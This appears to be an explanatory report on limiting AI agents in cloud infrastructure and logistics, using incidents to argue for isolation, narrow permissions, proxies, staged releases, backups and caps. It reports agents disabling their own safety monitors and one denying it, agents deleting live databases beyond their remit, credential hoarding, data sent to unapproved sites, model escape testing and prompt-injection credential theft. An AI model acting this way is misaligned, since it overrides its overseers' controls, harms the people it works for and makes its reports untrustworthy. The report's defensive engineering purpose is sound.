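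Kitson reports that this setup keeps some outside connections because some monitoring and testing still needs them, so OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now. To look for weaknesses, OpenAI told its strongest models to try to break out. They processed hundreds of billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and found real vulnerabilities, which OpenAI has worked to fix. OpenAI reports that its monitoring currently catches every attempt to get around the barriers, but accepts that more capable models may find weaknesses nobody knows about. It plans to keep training offline until it has stronger security.

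Isolation on this scale is expensive. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its ongoing work to separate its research systems more strictly had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Many training and testing jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure environments. OpenAI also estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covered.

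A stored copy of the web is also worse for practice. A model can read an old copy of a carrier's booking page, but it can't learn whether the carrier would accept a booking. The developer would have to build a simulated carrier too, and the simulation would be only as accurate as the developer's knowledge of real carriers.

OpenAI does not propose to isolate the models its customers use in the same way. One reason it gives for the difference is that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training. Customers' models also have other safeguards around them. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during cybersecurity tasks. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions.

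That is a large improvement, but it comes from one test, so a freight company can't assume the same figure for its own agent. Even if a safeguard cut the failure rate from 1 run in 100 to 1 in 10,000, a company would still see about 100 failures in a million runs.

### Listing the channels of a deployed system

After engineers disconnect what they can, they need to list the connections that remain in deployment. In PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security firm NyxLab, described the task as governing an AI's authority, deciding which actions need approval and keeping the AI within scope.

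*Securing AI testing environments*, guidance published on an Australian government cyber security site in November 2026, similarly starts by advising organisations to work out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The guidance does not cover systems in everyday use, but organisations can check those systems for possible misuse in the same way.

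For each channel, the engineer should write down six things.

The **purpose** of a channel is the part of the job that needs it. If nobody can name a purpose, the engineer should close the channel. A channel can also allow more than its purpose requires. AISI's agents had internet access so they could download tools, and some used it to contact strangers.

The effect of a message depends on its recipient. A payment system acts on it at once, while a person may stop to question it. Another AI agent may treat it as an instruction. In the AISI incident, one agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents reused accounts and files it had left behind.

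To find the **worst plausible effect**, the engineer should assume in turn that the agent has made a mistake, that an attacker has manipulated it through prompt injection, and that it is misaligned.

**Speed** here means how quickly harm could follow compared with how quickly someone would notice. A channel that sends one message a day can still be fast if nobody reads the messages for a month.

**Reversibility.** Some effects can be undone completely, some only with expense or other losses, and some not at all. For example, a company can cancel an order, but it can't make a supplier forget a confidential price.

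**Who can close it.** This should be a named person or team with the access to close the channel, including at night. The Australian guidance tells testers to rehearse their emergency shutdown, and a company should also rehearse closing each channel.

### Finding the worst effects with STPA

The worst plausible effect is the hardest entry to fill in, because people tend to think of accidents they have already seen. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, makes the search for that effect more systematic. Engineers already use it in fields such as aviation and car design.

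Many older methods start with a part that breaks and trace what follows. Leveson instead treats safety as a problem of control, in which a controller gives commands, receives feedback and acts on its picture of the situation. An accident can then happen even when every part works as designed, as in the insulin shortage.

STPA has four steps, which the medical supplier could apply to its purchasing agent as follows:

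1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss is that patients go without medicine. The matching hazard is that stock falls below what pharmacies will need before the next delivery.
2. Draw the control structure. The purchasing manager sets targets for the agent, the agent sends orders to manufacturers, and the manufacturers deliver to the warehouse. The warehouse's stock counts go back to the agent and the manager.
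3. Find the unsafe control actions, meaning the commands that would create a hazard in some situation.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about. The stock count might be a day old, for example, or an email might contain a prompt injection.

For the third step, STPA asks the same four questions about every command. Applied to "place an order for insulin", they give these results:

| Question | Unsafe action by the purchasing agent |
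|---|---|
| What if the agent doesn't give the command? | It places no order while stock is running low |
| What if it gives the command when it shouldn't? | It orders insulin that the warehouse has no refrigerated space for |
| What if the command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order? | It orders after the manufacturer's weekly deadline |
| What if the command stops too soon or goes on too long? | It cancels a standing order before demand has fallen |

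Asking the first question reveals a failure that a search through the agent's outputs would miss. An agent that fails to order insulin sends no message for a filter to block and no payment for a bank to question. The supplier needs a separate alarm on the stock level to catch the missed order.

STPA doesn't estimate how likely any of these events is, and its results depend on how well the analysts know the business. A warehouse worker may know that one refrigerator is unreliable when the engineer who drew the diagram doesn't.

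### An inventory for a purchasing agent

Suppose that the supplier's agent reads stock counts and emails, looks up products online, orders medicines and pays invoices. It also writes forecasts for the warehouse and recommends unusually large orders to the purchasing manager. Its inventory might look like this:

| Channel and purpose | Recipient | Worst plausible effect | Speed | Reversible? | Who can close it |
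|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders, to restock medicines | Manufacturers' order systems | Pharmacies run out of insulin | Seconds to send, days to notice | Usually, until the goods ship | Purchasing manager |
| Payments, to settle invoices | The supplier's bank | A large sum goes to a fraudster | Minutes | Often not | Head of finance, or the bank |
| Emails, to ask about prices and delivery | Manufacturers' sales staff | The agent reveals confidential prices or accepts bad terms | Seconds | Terms perhaps, prices no | IT administrator |
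| Web searches, to look up products | Outside websites | Search terms reveal confidential plans | Seconds | No | IT administrator |
| Forecasts, to plan storage | Warehouse staff and their software | Staff clear out stock that pharmacies will need | Hours to days | Only if staff notice in time | Warehouse manager |
| Recommendations on large orders | Purchasing manager | The manager approves a ruinous order | Minutes to hours | Usually, until the goods ship | Purchasing manager |

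Every web search sends out words that can contain things the supplier wants to keep private. This is easy to overlook because searches seem only to bring information in. The recommendations are also easy to overlook, because the manager, rather than the agent, acts on them.

The supplier can also roughly estimate the money at risk. If each order can be worth up to €5,000 and the agent can place 20 an hour, a fault that takes three hours to notice and another hour to stop could commit the supplier to 20 × 4 × €5,000 = €400,000. Halving the time to notice would reduce that by €150,000. The estimate leaves out the harm to patients who go without insulin, so the supplier shouldn't rank the channels by it alone.

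Engineers can then remove some rows from the list. The supplier's ordinary accounting software can pay any invoice that matches an order and a delivery, so the agent doesn't need to make payments. A nightly download of manufacturers' catalogues could replace the web searches, much as a stored web replaced the live one at OpenAI. The agent would then see prices up to a day old, which is probably acceptable for buying medicines but not for trading. The agent still has to place orders, because that is why the supplier has it, but engineers can limit those orders with narrower permissions.

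Finally, an engineer has to compare the inventory with the real system. Anthropic's records showed no internet connection for tests that had one, and a purchasing agent's inventory can be wrong in the same way. The engineer can check the agent's accounts and network logs for connections missing from the inventory, and try to reach outside addresses from the agent's own machine. The supplier should repeat these checks whenever the agent gets a new tool or account.

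## Cloud infrastructure: narrow permissions and reversible changes

A cloud provider's servers are behind locked doors, but its customers manage them by sending commands over a network. An AI agent that does this work needs the same connection. It has to read logs to learn why a website is slow, then restart a server, add more servers or undo a recent software update. Without the connection, it could only tell a person which commands to run.

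One such product is Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, for customers of its Azure cloud service. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. Microsoft says the agent works across all Azure services, and that customers can give it read-only access, require it to ask before acting, or let it act by itself.

An agent like this may also administer the systems meant to restrain it. A cloud's firewalls, access rights, logs and backups are software settings, and the same kinds of command can change them. In a Microsoft demonstration of a database repair, a person approved the fastest of three options, and Azure SRE Agent then opened the database to public network access and added a firewall rule. That was a sensible way to restore a test system quickly, but it shows that the agent could change the firewall.

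Agents have also switched off monitoring while doing ordinary work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases at OpenAI that October. One agent, which had orders not to send messages on the workplace chat app, turned off security alerts while it fixed a testing system. Three days later, another removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI has not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. Either way, engineers should run the monitor from an account the agent has no permission to change.

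### Permissions that fit the task

Least privilege is the rule that a system gets only the permissions its current task needs. Suppose a company sells cinema tickets through 1,000 identical web servers and one customer database, and uses an agent to keep the website running. The agent needs to read logs, restart web servers and add servers up to a set number, but it doesn't need to delete anything, change access rights or see customers' payment details.

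*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent's permissions should change as its task does, and widen only when someone explicitly authorises the increase. The ticket company could let its agent read logs at any time but grant it permission to restart servers only during an incident, for an hour at a time.

Engineers can also restrict the agent to narrower actions. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in service operations, favours a library of reversible, high-level actions with conditions a machine can check, rather than wider access to a command line. One action might be "restart one web server if at least 950 others are healthy". Engineers have to write each action in advance, so the agent will be less useful in an emergency nobody foresaw.

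A deletion in April 2026 shows what can happen without such limits. PocketOS, a maker of car rental software, kept its database with a cloud company called Railway. A coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus was working on a routine task for PocketOS when it decided that deleting a storage volume would help. According to Railway's account, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found a long-lived access token, which works much like a password, on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project. Railway handled the request like one from any other program and deleted the volume immediately.

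*AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. At first, the founder of PocketOS wrote that the company was rebuilding what it could from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later told Live Science that it had restored the data (*'I violated every principle I was given'*). A token limited to the right project would probably have made the accident much smaller, and one without permission to delete would have prevented it.

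People disagree more about an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that AWS engineers had let Amazon's Kiro coding agent make changes and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, a misconfigured role, which could have happened with any tool or by hand. It called the interruption brief but gave no duration. The interruption affected only one service, which helps customers track their costs, in one region. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* places that region in mainland China. Amazon also denied a second outage that the Financial Times had reported.

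An engineer would make much the same repair under either account. Amazon says the role gave more access than it should have, which is a failure of least privilege whether a person or an agent used it. Employees quoted in *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December* said the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which they would normally need. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

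Telling an agent not to change a system doesn't prevent changes if the agent still has permission to make them. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from the coding company Replit during a declared freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent had been told not to change anything, but its access still allowed it to delete the database.

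### Credentials the agent can use but not keep

Even an agent with few permissions has to prove its identity to use them. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), by Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, describes the trouble this caused during a year of running Azure SRE Agent. In an early test, the agent's temporary access to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, expired. The agent worked out how to request new access, got a researcher to complete the login and saved the new credentials for later. On another occasion, it found a customer's secret in stored code, quoted it in its findings and wrote it to memory with a note never to use it. The secret was then in two more places where nobody would think to replace it.

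Neither case involved an attacker. Mehta and Agarwal concluded that an agent will eventually do anything its environment permits, so the controls must be outside that environment. In the original design, the agent's code ran on the same machine as the software governing it. Microsoft moved the code into a separate, small virtual machine with no access to the governing software or its secrets.

Programs inside the virtual machine still have to log in to other services, so Microsoft gives them placeholders instead of real credentials:

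1. A program asks for access in the normal way and receives a placeholder that has no value anywhere else.
2. It sends its request, with the placeholder, to a proxy. This is a program outside the virtual machine that all outgoing traffic must pass through.
3. The proxy checks that the placeholder belongs to the current task, destination and operation, and that nobody has used it before.
4. If everything matches, the proxy replaces the placeholder with a real, short-lived credential and sends the request on.

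The real credential never enters the virtual machine, so the agent can't save it and an attacker who takes over the agent can't copy it. Setting credentials to expire adds some protection if one leaks. The token in the PocketOS case was dangerous partly because it still worked when the agent found it.

Secrets can still reach the agent as ordinary data, such as a password in a log file. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes the secrets it recognises from a tool's output before the model reads it.

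### Permitted destinations

An agent that can send data anywhere can leak it. Azure SRE Agent once needed to read a screenshot but had no tool for it, so it sent the image to a free text-recognition website. It was a test image, but it could have contained customer data. Microsoft now blocks every outgoing connection that its engineers haven't specifically allowed.

A list of allowed destinations can permit much more than it appears to. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw that outside researchers found in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so their address was on the list. But those servers also accept file uploads to any Anthropic customer's account. A prompt injection in a malicious file could therefore make Claude send the user's other files to an attacker's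 account, and the proxy would let them through because the address was approved.

Anthropic now thinks of each entry on the list as permission to use every function the agent can reach at that address, whereas it previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. If the ticket company allows a file-sharing site so that its agent can download updates, it has also allowed the agent to upload customer records there, to anyone's account. To fix the problem in Cowork, Anthropic changed the proxy to pass a request to Anthropic's servers only if it carries the credential issued for that session. For other sites, an engineer can restrict which account and operations the agent may use, or copy the needed files to an internal server and remove the site from the list.

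These limits matter most when a model has no reason to suspect its instructions. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving a malicious prompt to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In 24 of 25 runs, Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The instructions had come from its user and looked like routine work. Anthropic concluded that the only defences that work in such a case are limits on which files an agent can read and where it can send them.

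Isolation also made Cowork harder to watch, because the security software that companies often install to detect suspicious activity on staff computers couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can collect Cowork's logs afterwards, but Anthropic accepts that this doesn't replace live monitoring. Anthropic also found that widely used virtualisation software held up well, while the proxy it had written itself failed. A company that builds its own proxy should therefore expect flaws and plan to test it at least as thoroughly as the products around it.

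### One program proposes and another executes

Good credentials and a short list of allowed destinations don't stop an agent from taking a permitted action that is wrong. For example, Microsoft had told its agent to shut down certain virtual machines only after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent recalled a similar case in which shutting down had been safe, and went ahead with the shutdown.

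Engineers can guard against this by letting the agent propose a change and having a separate program carry it out only if all five results are present, however confident the agent is. Microsoft currently lets Azure SRE Agent read freely, makes every change wait for a person's approval and blocks deletions. This is safe but slow, and people who have to approve too many requests stop reading them. Microsoft is therefore building a guard that scores each action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence is, so that low-risk changes can go ahead without approval. Microsoft admits that the guard is the least settled part of its design.

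The executing program needs to check more than who sent a request. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a proposed control system for agents that manage infrastructure, points out that a login doesn't show that anyone approved the request, or that its details still match what they approved. It also describes how a lost reply can lead to the same change being made twice. If the ticket company's agent asks for 50 more servers and gets no reply, it can't tell whether the request worked, so it might ask again and end up with 100. The executing program can prevent this by numbering each approved change and refusing to carry out the same one twice.

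Checking one action at a time can miss a harmful combination. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) describes an agent that tries to fix a slow service by changing the network, adding capacity, replacing credentials, returning to an older software version and exporting the logs. Each step is plausible, but together they could expose private services, exceed the budget, break logins, bring back an old security flaw and leak personal data. An executor needs a record of what the agent has already done, as well as the latest request.

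Separation can also fail without any AI. On 19 and 20 October 2025, AWS had a disruption in Northern Virginia that lasted about 14 and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the automation that manages internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. A program called the Planner drew up lists of addresses, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied them. Each Enactor checked only once, before it started, that its list was newer than the current one.

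That night, one Enactor ran unusually slowly. By the time it updated DynamoDB's main address, its check was out of date, and it replaced a newer list with an old one. Another Enactor, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted the list that had become active, removing every address for the service. The automation couldn't repair this, so engineers had to fix it.

AWS restored the addresses in under three hours, but the failure caused backlogs in other services that took much longer to clear. The automation lacked a check at the moment of the change. An approved proposal from an AI agent can go stale in the same way, especially if it waits an hour for human review, so the executor should repeat its checks immediately before it acts.

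### Releasing a change in stages

Some faulty changes will pass every check. Engineers limit the damage by releasing a change to a few servers first and watching what happens before releasing it to more. If something goes wrong, they stop the release and undo the change.

Suppose the ticket company's agent writes an update that disables every server it reaches. The company releases updates to 1 percent of its servers, then 10 percent, then all of them. Its monitoring has a 90 percent chance of catching the fault at each of the first two stages.

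| What happens | Probability | Servers affected | Probability × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring catches the fault at the first stage | 0.9 | 1% | 0.9% |
| Monitoring misses it once, then catches it | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 10% | 0.9% |
| Monitoring misses it twice | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 100% | 1.0% |

The expected share is 0.9 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 2.8 percent, or 28 of the 1,000 servers. If the company had updated all its servers at once, it would have lost all 1,000.

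This calculation assumes that the two chances to catch the fault are independent, which may be optimistic. If the monitor misses the fault at 1 percent because it doesn't measure the right thing, it will also miss it at 10 percent. In the worst case, the second stage adds nothing, and the expected share is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9 percent.

If a fault stays silent until the full release, the monitor detects no problem at either stage, the update goes to every server, and the expected share is 100 percent. If 5 percent of faults are silent and the rest behave as in the table, the expected share is 0.95 × 2.8% + 0.05 × 100% = 7.7 percent, with silent faults accounting for about two-thirds of it. Raising the monitor's success rate from 90 to 99 percent at each stage would only reduce the total to about 6 percent.

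Google had a fault of this kind in June 2025. According to its incident report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Google added a feature on 29 May to the software that checks customers' usage quotas, and released it region by region. The faulty code never ran during the release because only a certain kind of policy change would trigger it. On 12 June, someone inserted a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied the policy around the world within seconds, and the quota software crashed in every region. According to Google's first analysis, reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, most regions recovered within two hours, but one took much longer.

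Google had released the code in stages, but not the data that the code read. It also had no feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on new code gradually after installing it. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes Google as saying that, with a flag, it would have caught the fault before the software reached customers. The ticket company could deliberately feed blank and damaged data to its first ten servers. Waiting longer would not necessarily help, since Google's fault went unnoticed for two weeks.

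Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had a similar gap. It released new software in stages, but settings changes reached its whole network within seconds. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes the two outages that followed. On 18 November 2025, its network failed to deliver traffic for about two hours and ten minutes after an automatic update to a machine-learning system that detects bots. On 5 December, a change to a security tool took down 28 percent of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare now releases most settings changes in stages too, often starting with customers on its free plan, and its software automatically undoes a change if it detects a problem.

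An agent shouldn't be able to change or bypass these safeguards. If the ticket company's agent can edit the monitor's alarm levels or skip a stage, the 90 percent in the calculation can't be relied on.

### Backups and rollback

Staged release suits large numbers of interchangeable servers, but the ticket company has only one customer database. Testing a deletion on 1 percent of it wouldn't show whether the rest would be safe. To protect its data, the company needs a copy that the agent can't delete and a tested way to restore it, which engineers call rollback.

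Before the PocketOS deletion, Railway kept volumes for 48 hours after a customer deleted them on its website, but deleted them immediately and permanently when a program sent the same command directly. Railway knew about this difference, which an employee explained in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the company's help forum, after a customer lost a volume on 13 April 2026. After the PocketOS case, Railway (2026) extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs.

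PocketOS got its data back because Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. The agent's command had made PocketOS's ordinary backups appear unavailable, since deleting a volume also deleted the backups attached to it. Railway now delays that deletion as well, and said in the forum thread *What are best practices for backing up the production data?* that it was separating backups from volumes. The ticket company could go further and keep its backups in a separate account for which the agent has no credentials.

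According to its documentation, Railway also has a file-deletion command that refuses to run for an AI agent. This could prevent some accidents, but the PocketOS agent contacted the service directly instead of using Railway's commands. Microsoft found a similar gap in its own product, where the agent could still carry out a blocked action through a different tool. A limit on the account is more reliable because it applies whichever tool the agent uses.

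Rollback can be slow even with good records. On 20 February 2026, a clean-up program at Cloudflare began withdrawing customers' blocks of internet addresses. It should have requested a list of only the blocks awaiting deletion, but a bug made it request every block. It withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks before an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). The harm would have been worse if the program had withdrawn them all at once.

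Some customers could restore their own addresses from Cloudflare's website. For about 300 blocks, the program had also deleted the related settings, and engineers had to restore these across the whole network. Cloudflare says the outage lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes, but the start and end times in its timeline are an hour closer together. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) notes that the program was part of the work Cloudflare had begun after its 2025 outages to make changes safer.

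Cloudflare was still building a system to quickly restore a saved version of its settings, and it had no limit on how fast a program could delete things. A cap of 50 deletions an hour would have held the loss to about 1 percent of the blocks. Cloudflare plans a circuit breaker that halts unusually fast or broad changes. After its October outage, AWS said it would limit how much capacity one of its automatic systems can remove. An AI agent needs a cap like this at least as much as a clean-up program does, because it can also send commands faster than people can follow them.

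Engineers also need access to a system to restore it. Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own products, so an outage could lock out the people trying to fix it. The company has since built backup access methods for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using them in April 2026. Engineers must also know which changes to undo. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) recommends detailed logs that link each change to the operation that made it. The agent should not have permission to edit these logs.

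A company can only roll back systems it controls. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed design for safer agents, has the system save its state before every destructive action. It acknowledges that this can't reverse an email or a request to another company's service, so it calls for human approval before irreversible actions. The ticket company can restore its database in an afternoon, but if its agent has already emailed 50,000 customers to say that their film is cancelled, many of them won't turn up.

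## Logistics: spending caps, spare stock and manual operation

A logistics company can roll back even less than a cloud customer, because its orders are for physical goods. A manufacturer that receives an order for 5,000 boxes of syringes buys plastic, books a truck and clears warehouse space, and a cancellation doesn't undo any of that. The logistics company therefore has to limit the size of bad orders and be able to keep delivering while someone repairs the damage.

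### What AI does in logistics

Amazon uses a system that forecasts demand for more than 400 million products a day, sets how much of each to stock in which warehouse, and coordinates shipments from millions of outside sellers. A newer forecasting model also accounts for weather and holidays. Amazon says it contributed to a 20 percent improvement in regional forecasts for millions of popular items. Another model identifies the entrance and parking spot a delivery driver should use.

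In Amazon's warehouses, a model called DeepFleet coordinates the robots' movements. Amazon introduced it in July 2025, when its fleet reached a million robots, and expected it to make their travel about 10 percent more efficient, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025).

Small firms are automating too. Peacock Salt, a Scottish distributor, has an AI agent designed to handle around 30,000 orders a year (Peachey, 2026, *Salt distributor deploys AI to automate 30,000 orders a year*). More than half of the organisations in another study expect AI to make or carry out over a quarter of their warehouse decisions by 2028 (Peachey, 2026, *AI could make a quarter of warehouse decisions autonomously by 2028*).

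Agents can also negotiate. In an experiment at Anthropic, AI agents traded real goods on behalf of staff, and no person approved the deals.

Most of this work depends on people and systems outside the company:

| Function | What the AI decides | Whom it must reach |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | How much customers will buy | Retailers and weather services, for data |
| Ordering | What to buy, and when | Suppliers |
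| Routing | Which carrier, road or ship to use | Carriers, drivers, ports and customs offices |
| Warehouse control | Where goods and robots go | Mainly the company's own machines |
| Negotiation | Prices and delivery terms | Suppliers' sales staff, or their agents |

Moving one shipping container can involve up to 30 parties who communicate up to 200 times, according to Maersk's *Annual Report 2017* (2018).

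Warehouse control needs the fewest outside connections, and a fence helps most there because it keeps staff out of the robots' reach. But suppose the company's ordering agent confuses boxes of 24 with single items. Within seconds, it could send a thousand suppliers orders 24 times too large, each of which would look like a normal request from a regular customer. A fence around the warehouse would not prevent the harm, which would occur in the suppliers' factories, on the roads and in the company's bank account.

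### How NotPetya shut down Maersk

In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya disabled the computers of Maersk, a Danish company that ships about a fifth of the world's containers. NotPetya displayed a ransom note, but its purpose was destruction. The incident involved no AI, but it is the best-known case of a connected logistics firm losing its systems.

Attackers hid the malware in a legitimate update to M.E.Doc, a tax program that companies doing business in Ukraine essentially had to use. A server in Maersk's Ukrainian office downloaded the update on 22 June, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). When an administrator logged in to the server four days later, the malware stole the administrator's credentials. On 27 June it spread through Maersk's network in seven minutes and encrypted the infected machines in about an hour.

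Maersk had to replace 49,000 computers and 3,500 of its 6,200 servers. Cranes and entry gates had problems at 17 of its port terminals. Its Los Angeles terminal stayed closed until 1 July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017). Some terminals needed extra storage space for export containers because staff couldn't look up the bookings (Port Economics, Management and Policy, *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk*).

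To rebuild its network, Maersk needed a copy of its Active Directory, the Microsoft system that records which people and machines may log in to which systems. The malware had destroyed the main copy and the online backups, but one copy survived in Lagos, where a power cut had taken the office offline before the attack. Maersk flew it to Copenhagen, and the directory took nine days to recover, according to Andrew Powell, Maersk's security chief, in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*.

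The power cut had accidentally put one backup behind an air gap. Maersk could not have taken bookings from a system isolated in this way, but the backup was enough to restart the network. Riviera reports in *Maersk's chief information security officer shares how the company changed* that Powell later said companies need to keep offline backups and regularly check that they work.

Maersk also needed 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM to supplement its technology staff of about 2,000. Adam Banks, who led the recovery, estimates in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* that the Lagos copy saved up to four weeks.

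Accounts of the recovery time and cost differ, partly because they count different things. Idaho National Laboratory says Maersk recovered its global applications in 13 days and all its systems in several weeks, while Banks says the business took three months to come fully back online. Maersk told shareholders that the attack had reduced its profits by $250–300 million. In 2025, Banks put the cost at $700 million, not counting lost revenue. Maersk's figure is probably more reliable, since the company published it within a year of the attack.

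### Experiments with AI-run businesses

NotPetya shows what a logistics firm can lose, but not how an AI agent would run one. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested this on a very small scale. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office, with help from the AI safety firm Andon Labs. Claude found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers.

The shop lost money. Staff talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. The agent was good at finding suppliers, but Anthropic concluded that it made too many mistakes to be worth hiring.

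According to the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, the shop could store about 30 of each product and the agent was not to order "excessively larger" amounts. That wording leaves the agent to decide what counts as excessive, whereas a hard limit (a cap enforced by something the AI can't change) would reject any order above the cap.

In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent better tools, including a record of what it had paid for its stock. Weeks with losses became rare. One of the most useful changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before it quoted them. The agent still had no access to payments, so a person checked every purchase.

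Anthropic also added an AI "CEO" to supervise the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled, and the CEO approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. It also supported a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, until an employee pointed out that US law bans such contracts. Anthropic noted that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once.

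Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, tested agents in a simulated supply chain called the Beer Game. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order from the next firm up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and shipments usually take two weeks to arrive. Players pay for the stock they hold and for orders they can't fill on time.

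When customers start buying slightly more, each firm in the supply chain tends to overreact to the order it receives, so a small change in shop sales becomes a large swing in factory orders. Economists call this the bullwhip effect.

The best AI setup cost up to 80 percent less than teams of students playing under the same conditions. But the results varied widely between runs, even though customer demand was identical each time:

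| Setup | Average cost over 30 runs | Worst run | Variation (standard deviation ÷ average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending cap | About 1,240 | About 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B trained on the whole chain's costs | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Asking the model for each decision 100 times and taking the most common answer did not help. Long and colleagues think the model lacked a sound rule for ordering, so it repeated the same poor reasoning.

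The cap limited spending to twice total customer demand. It reduced the average cost by 22 percent and the worst cost by 45 percent. Elsewhere, the paper reports an average saving of only 3 percent for the same model, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The cap helped every model tested.

Training worked better still, but only when the agents learned from the costs of the whole chain. When each firm's agent learned only from its own costs, the chain did worse than with no extra training. Real suppliers and customers are usually separate companies that don't share cost data, so a cap is often more practical.

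*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also found the bullwhip effect in teams of AI agents, although their orders were steadier than human players' orders. On this evidence, an agent may well order better than people on average and still have an occasional run bad enough to need a hard limit.

### Limits on orders

The medical supplier's purchasing agent needs caps on the size of each order, the total per day and the number of orders per hour. The ordering system should enforce these caps from an account the agent can't change.

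Suppose the supplier sells 40,000 units a day and normally orders the same number. If the agent mistakenly orders 40,000 boxes of 24 instead of 40,000 single units, it will buy 960,000 units a day. After two days the surplus will be 1.84 million units, or 46 days of sales. With a daily cap of 80,000 units, the surplus would be only 80,000, or two days of sales.

A tight cap can stop the agent from responding to a real emergency. In the Beer Game, the researchers knew total demand in advance, but the medical supplier doesn't know when an epidemic will double demand. Orders above the cap should therefore go to the purchasing manager for a decision.

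Spending caps don't help when the agent fails to place an order. Besides the low-stock alarm, the supplier can use an ordinary program that sends a fixed order whenever stock falls below a set level and the agent hasn't reordered.

The manufacturer could add another check by holding any order more than three times a customer's usual size until a named person confirms it through a phone number already on file. The buyer's agent can't switch this rule off because it runs on another company's system. If 1 percent of 30,000 orders a year triggered the rule, staff would handle 300 calls, or about one per working day.

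Manufacturers want to sell, so they have some reason to skip the call. They may also use an AI agent to receive orders, and if it runs on the same model as the buyer's agent, it may miss the same errors. A fixed threshold is therefore safer here than a check by a second model.

### Interlocks on machinery

Each machine also needs an interlock, because a cap on orders won't protect someone standing in front of a robot. The interlock stops the machine when conditions are unsafe, regardless of commands from the fleet's software. For example, it can cut power to the motor when a scanner detects a person.

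The interlock has to be independent of the AI. If the fleet software can change the scanner's settings, one fault could send a robot towards a worker and disable the device that should stop it. This will matter more as robots accept a wider range of commands. Amazon is working on robots that follow spoken instructions, such as a request to load a trailer with all the containers in an area. If a robot misinterprets an instruction, the interlock should still prevent it from hitting anyone.

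Stopping is sometimes unsafe. A cold store full of insulin has to keep cooling when the central software fails, so it needs a local thermostat that keeps working and rejects settings outside the safe range. After the NotPetya cyberattack, Maersk gave priority to its temperature-controlled shipments.

### How much spare stock to hold

Spare stock gives a company time to recover. If deliveries stop completely, the shortfall is:

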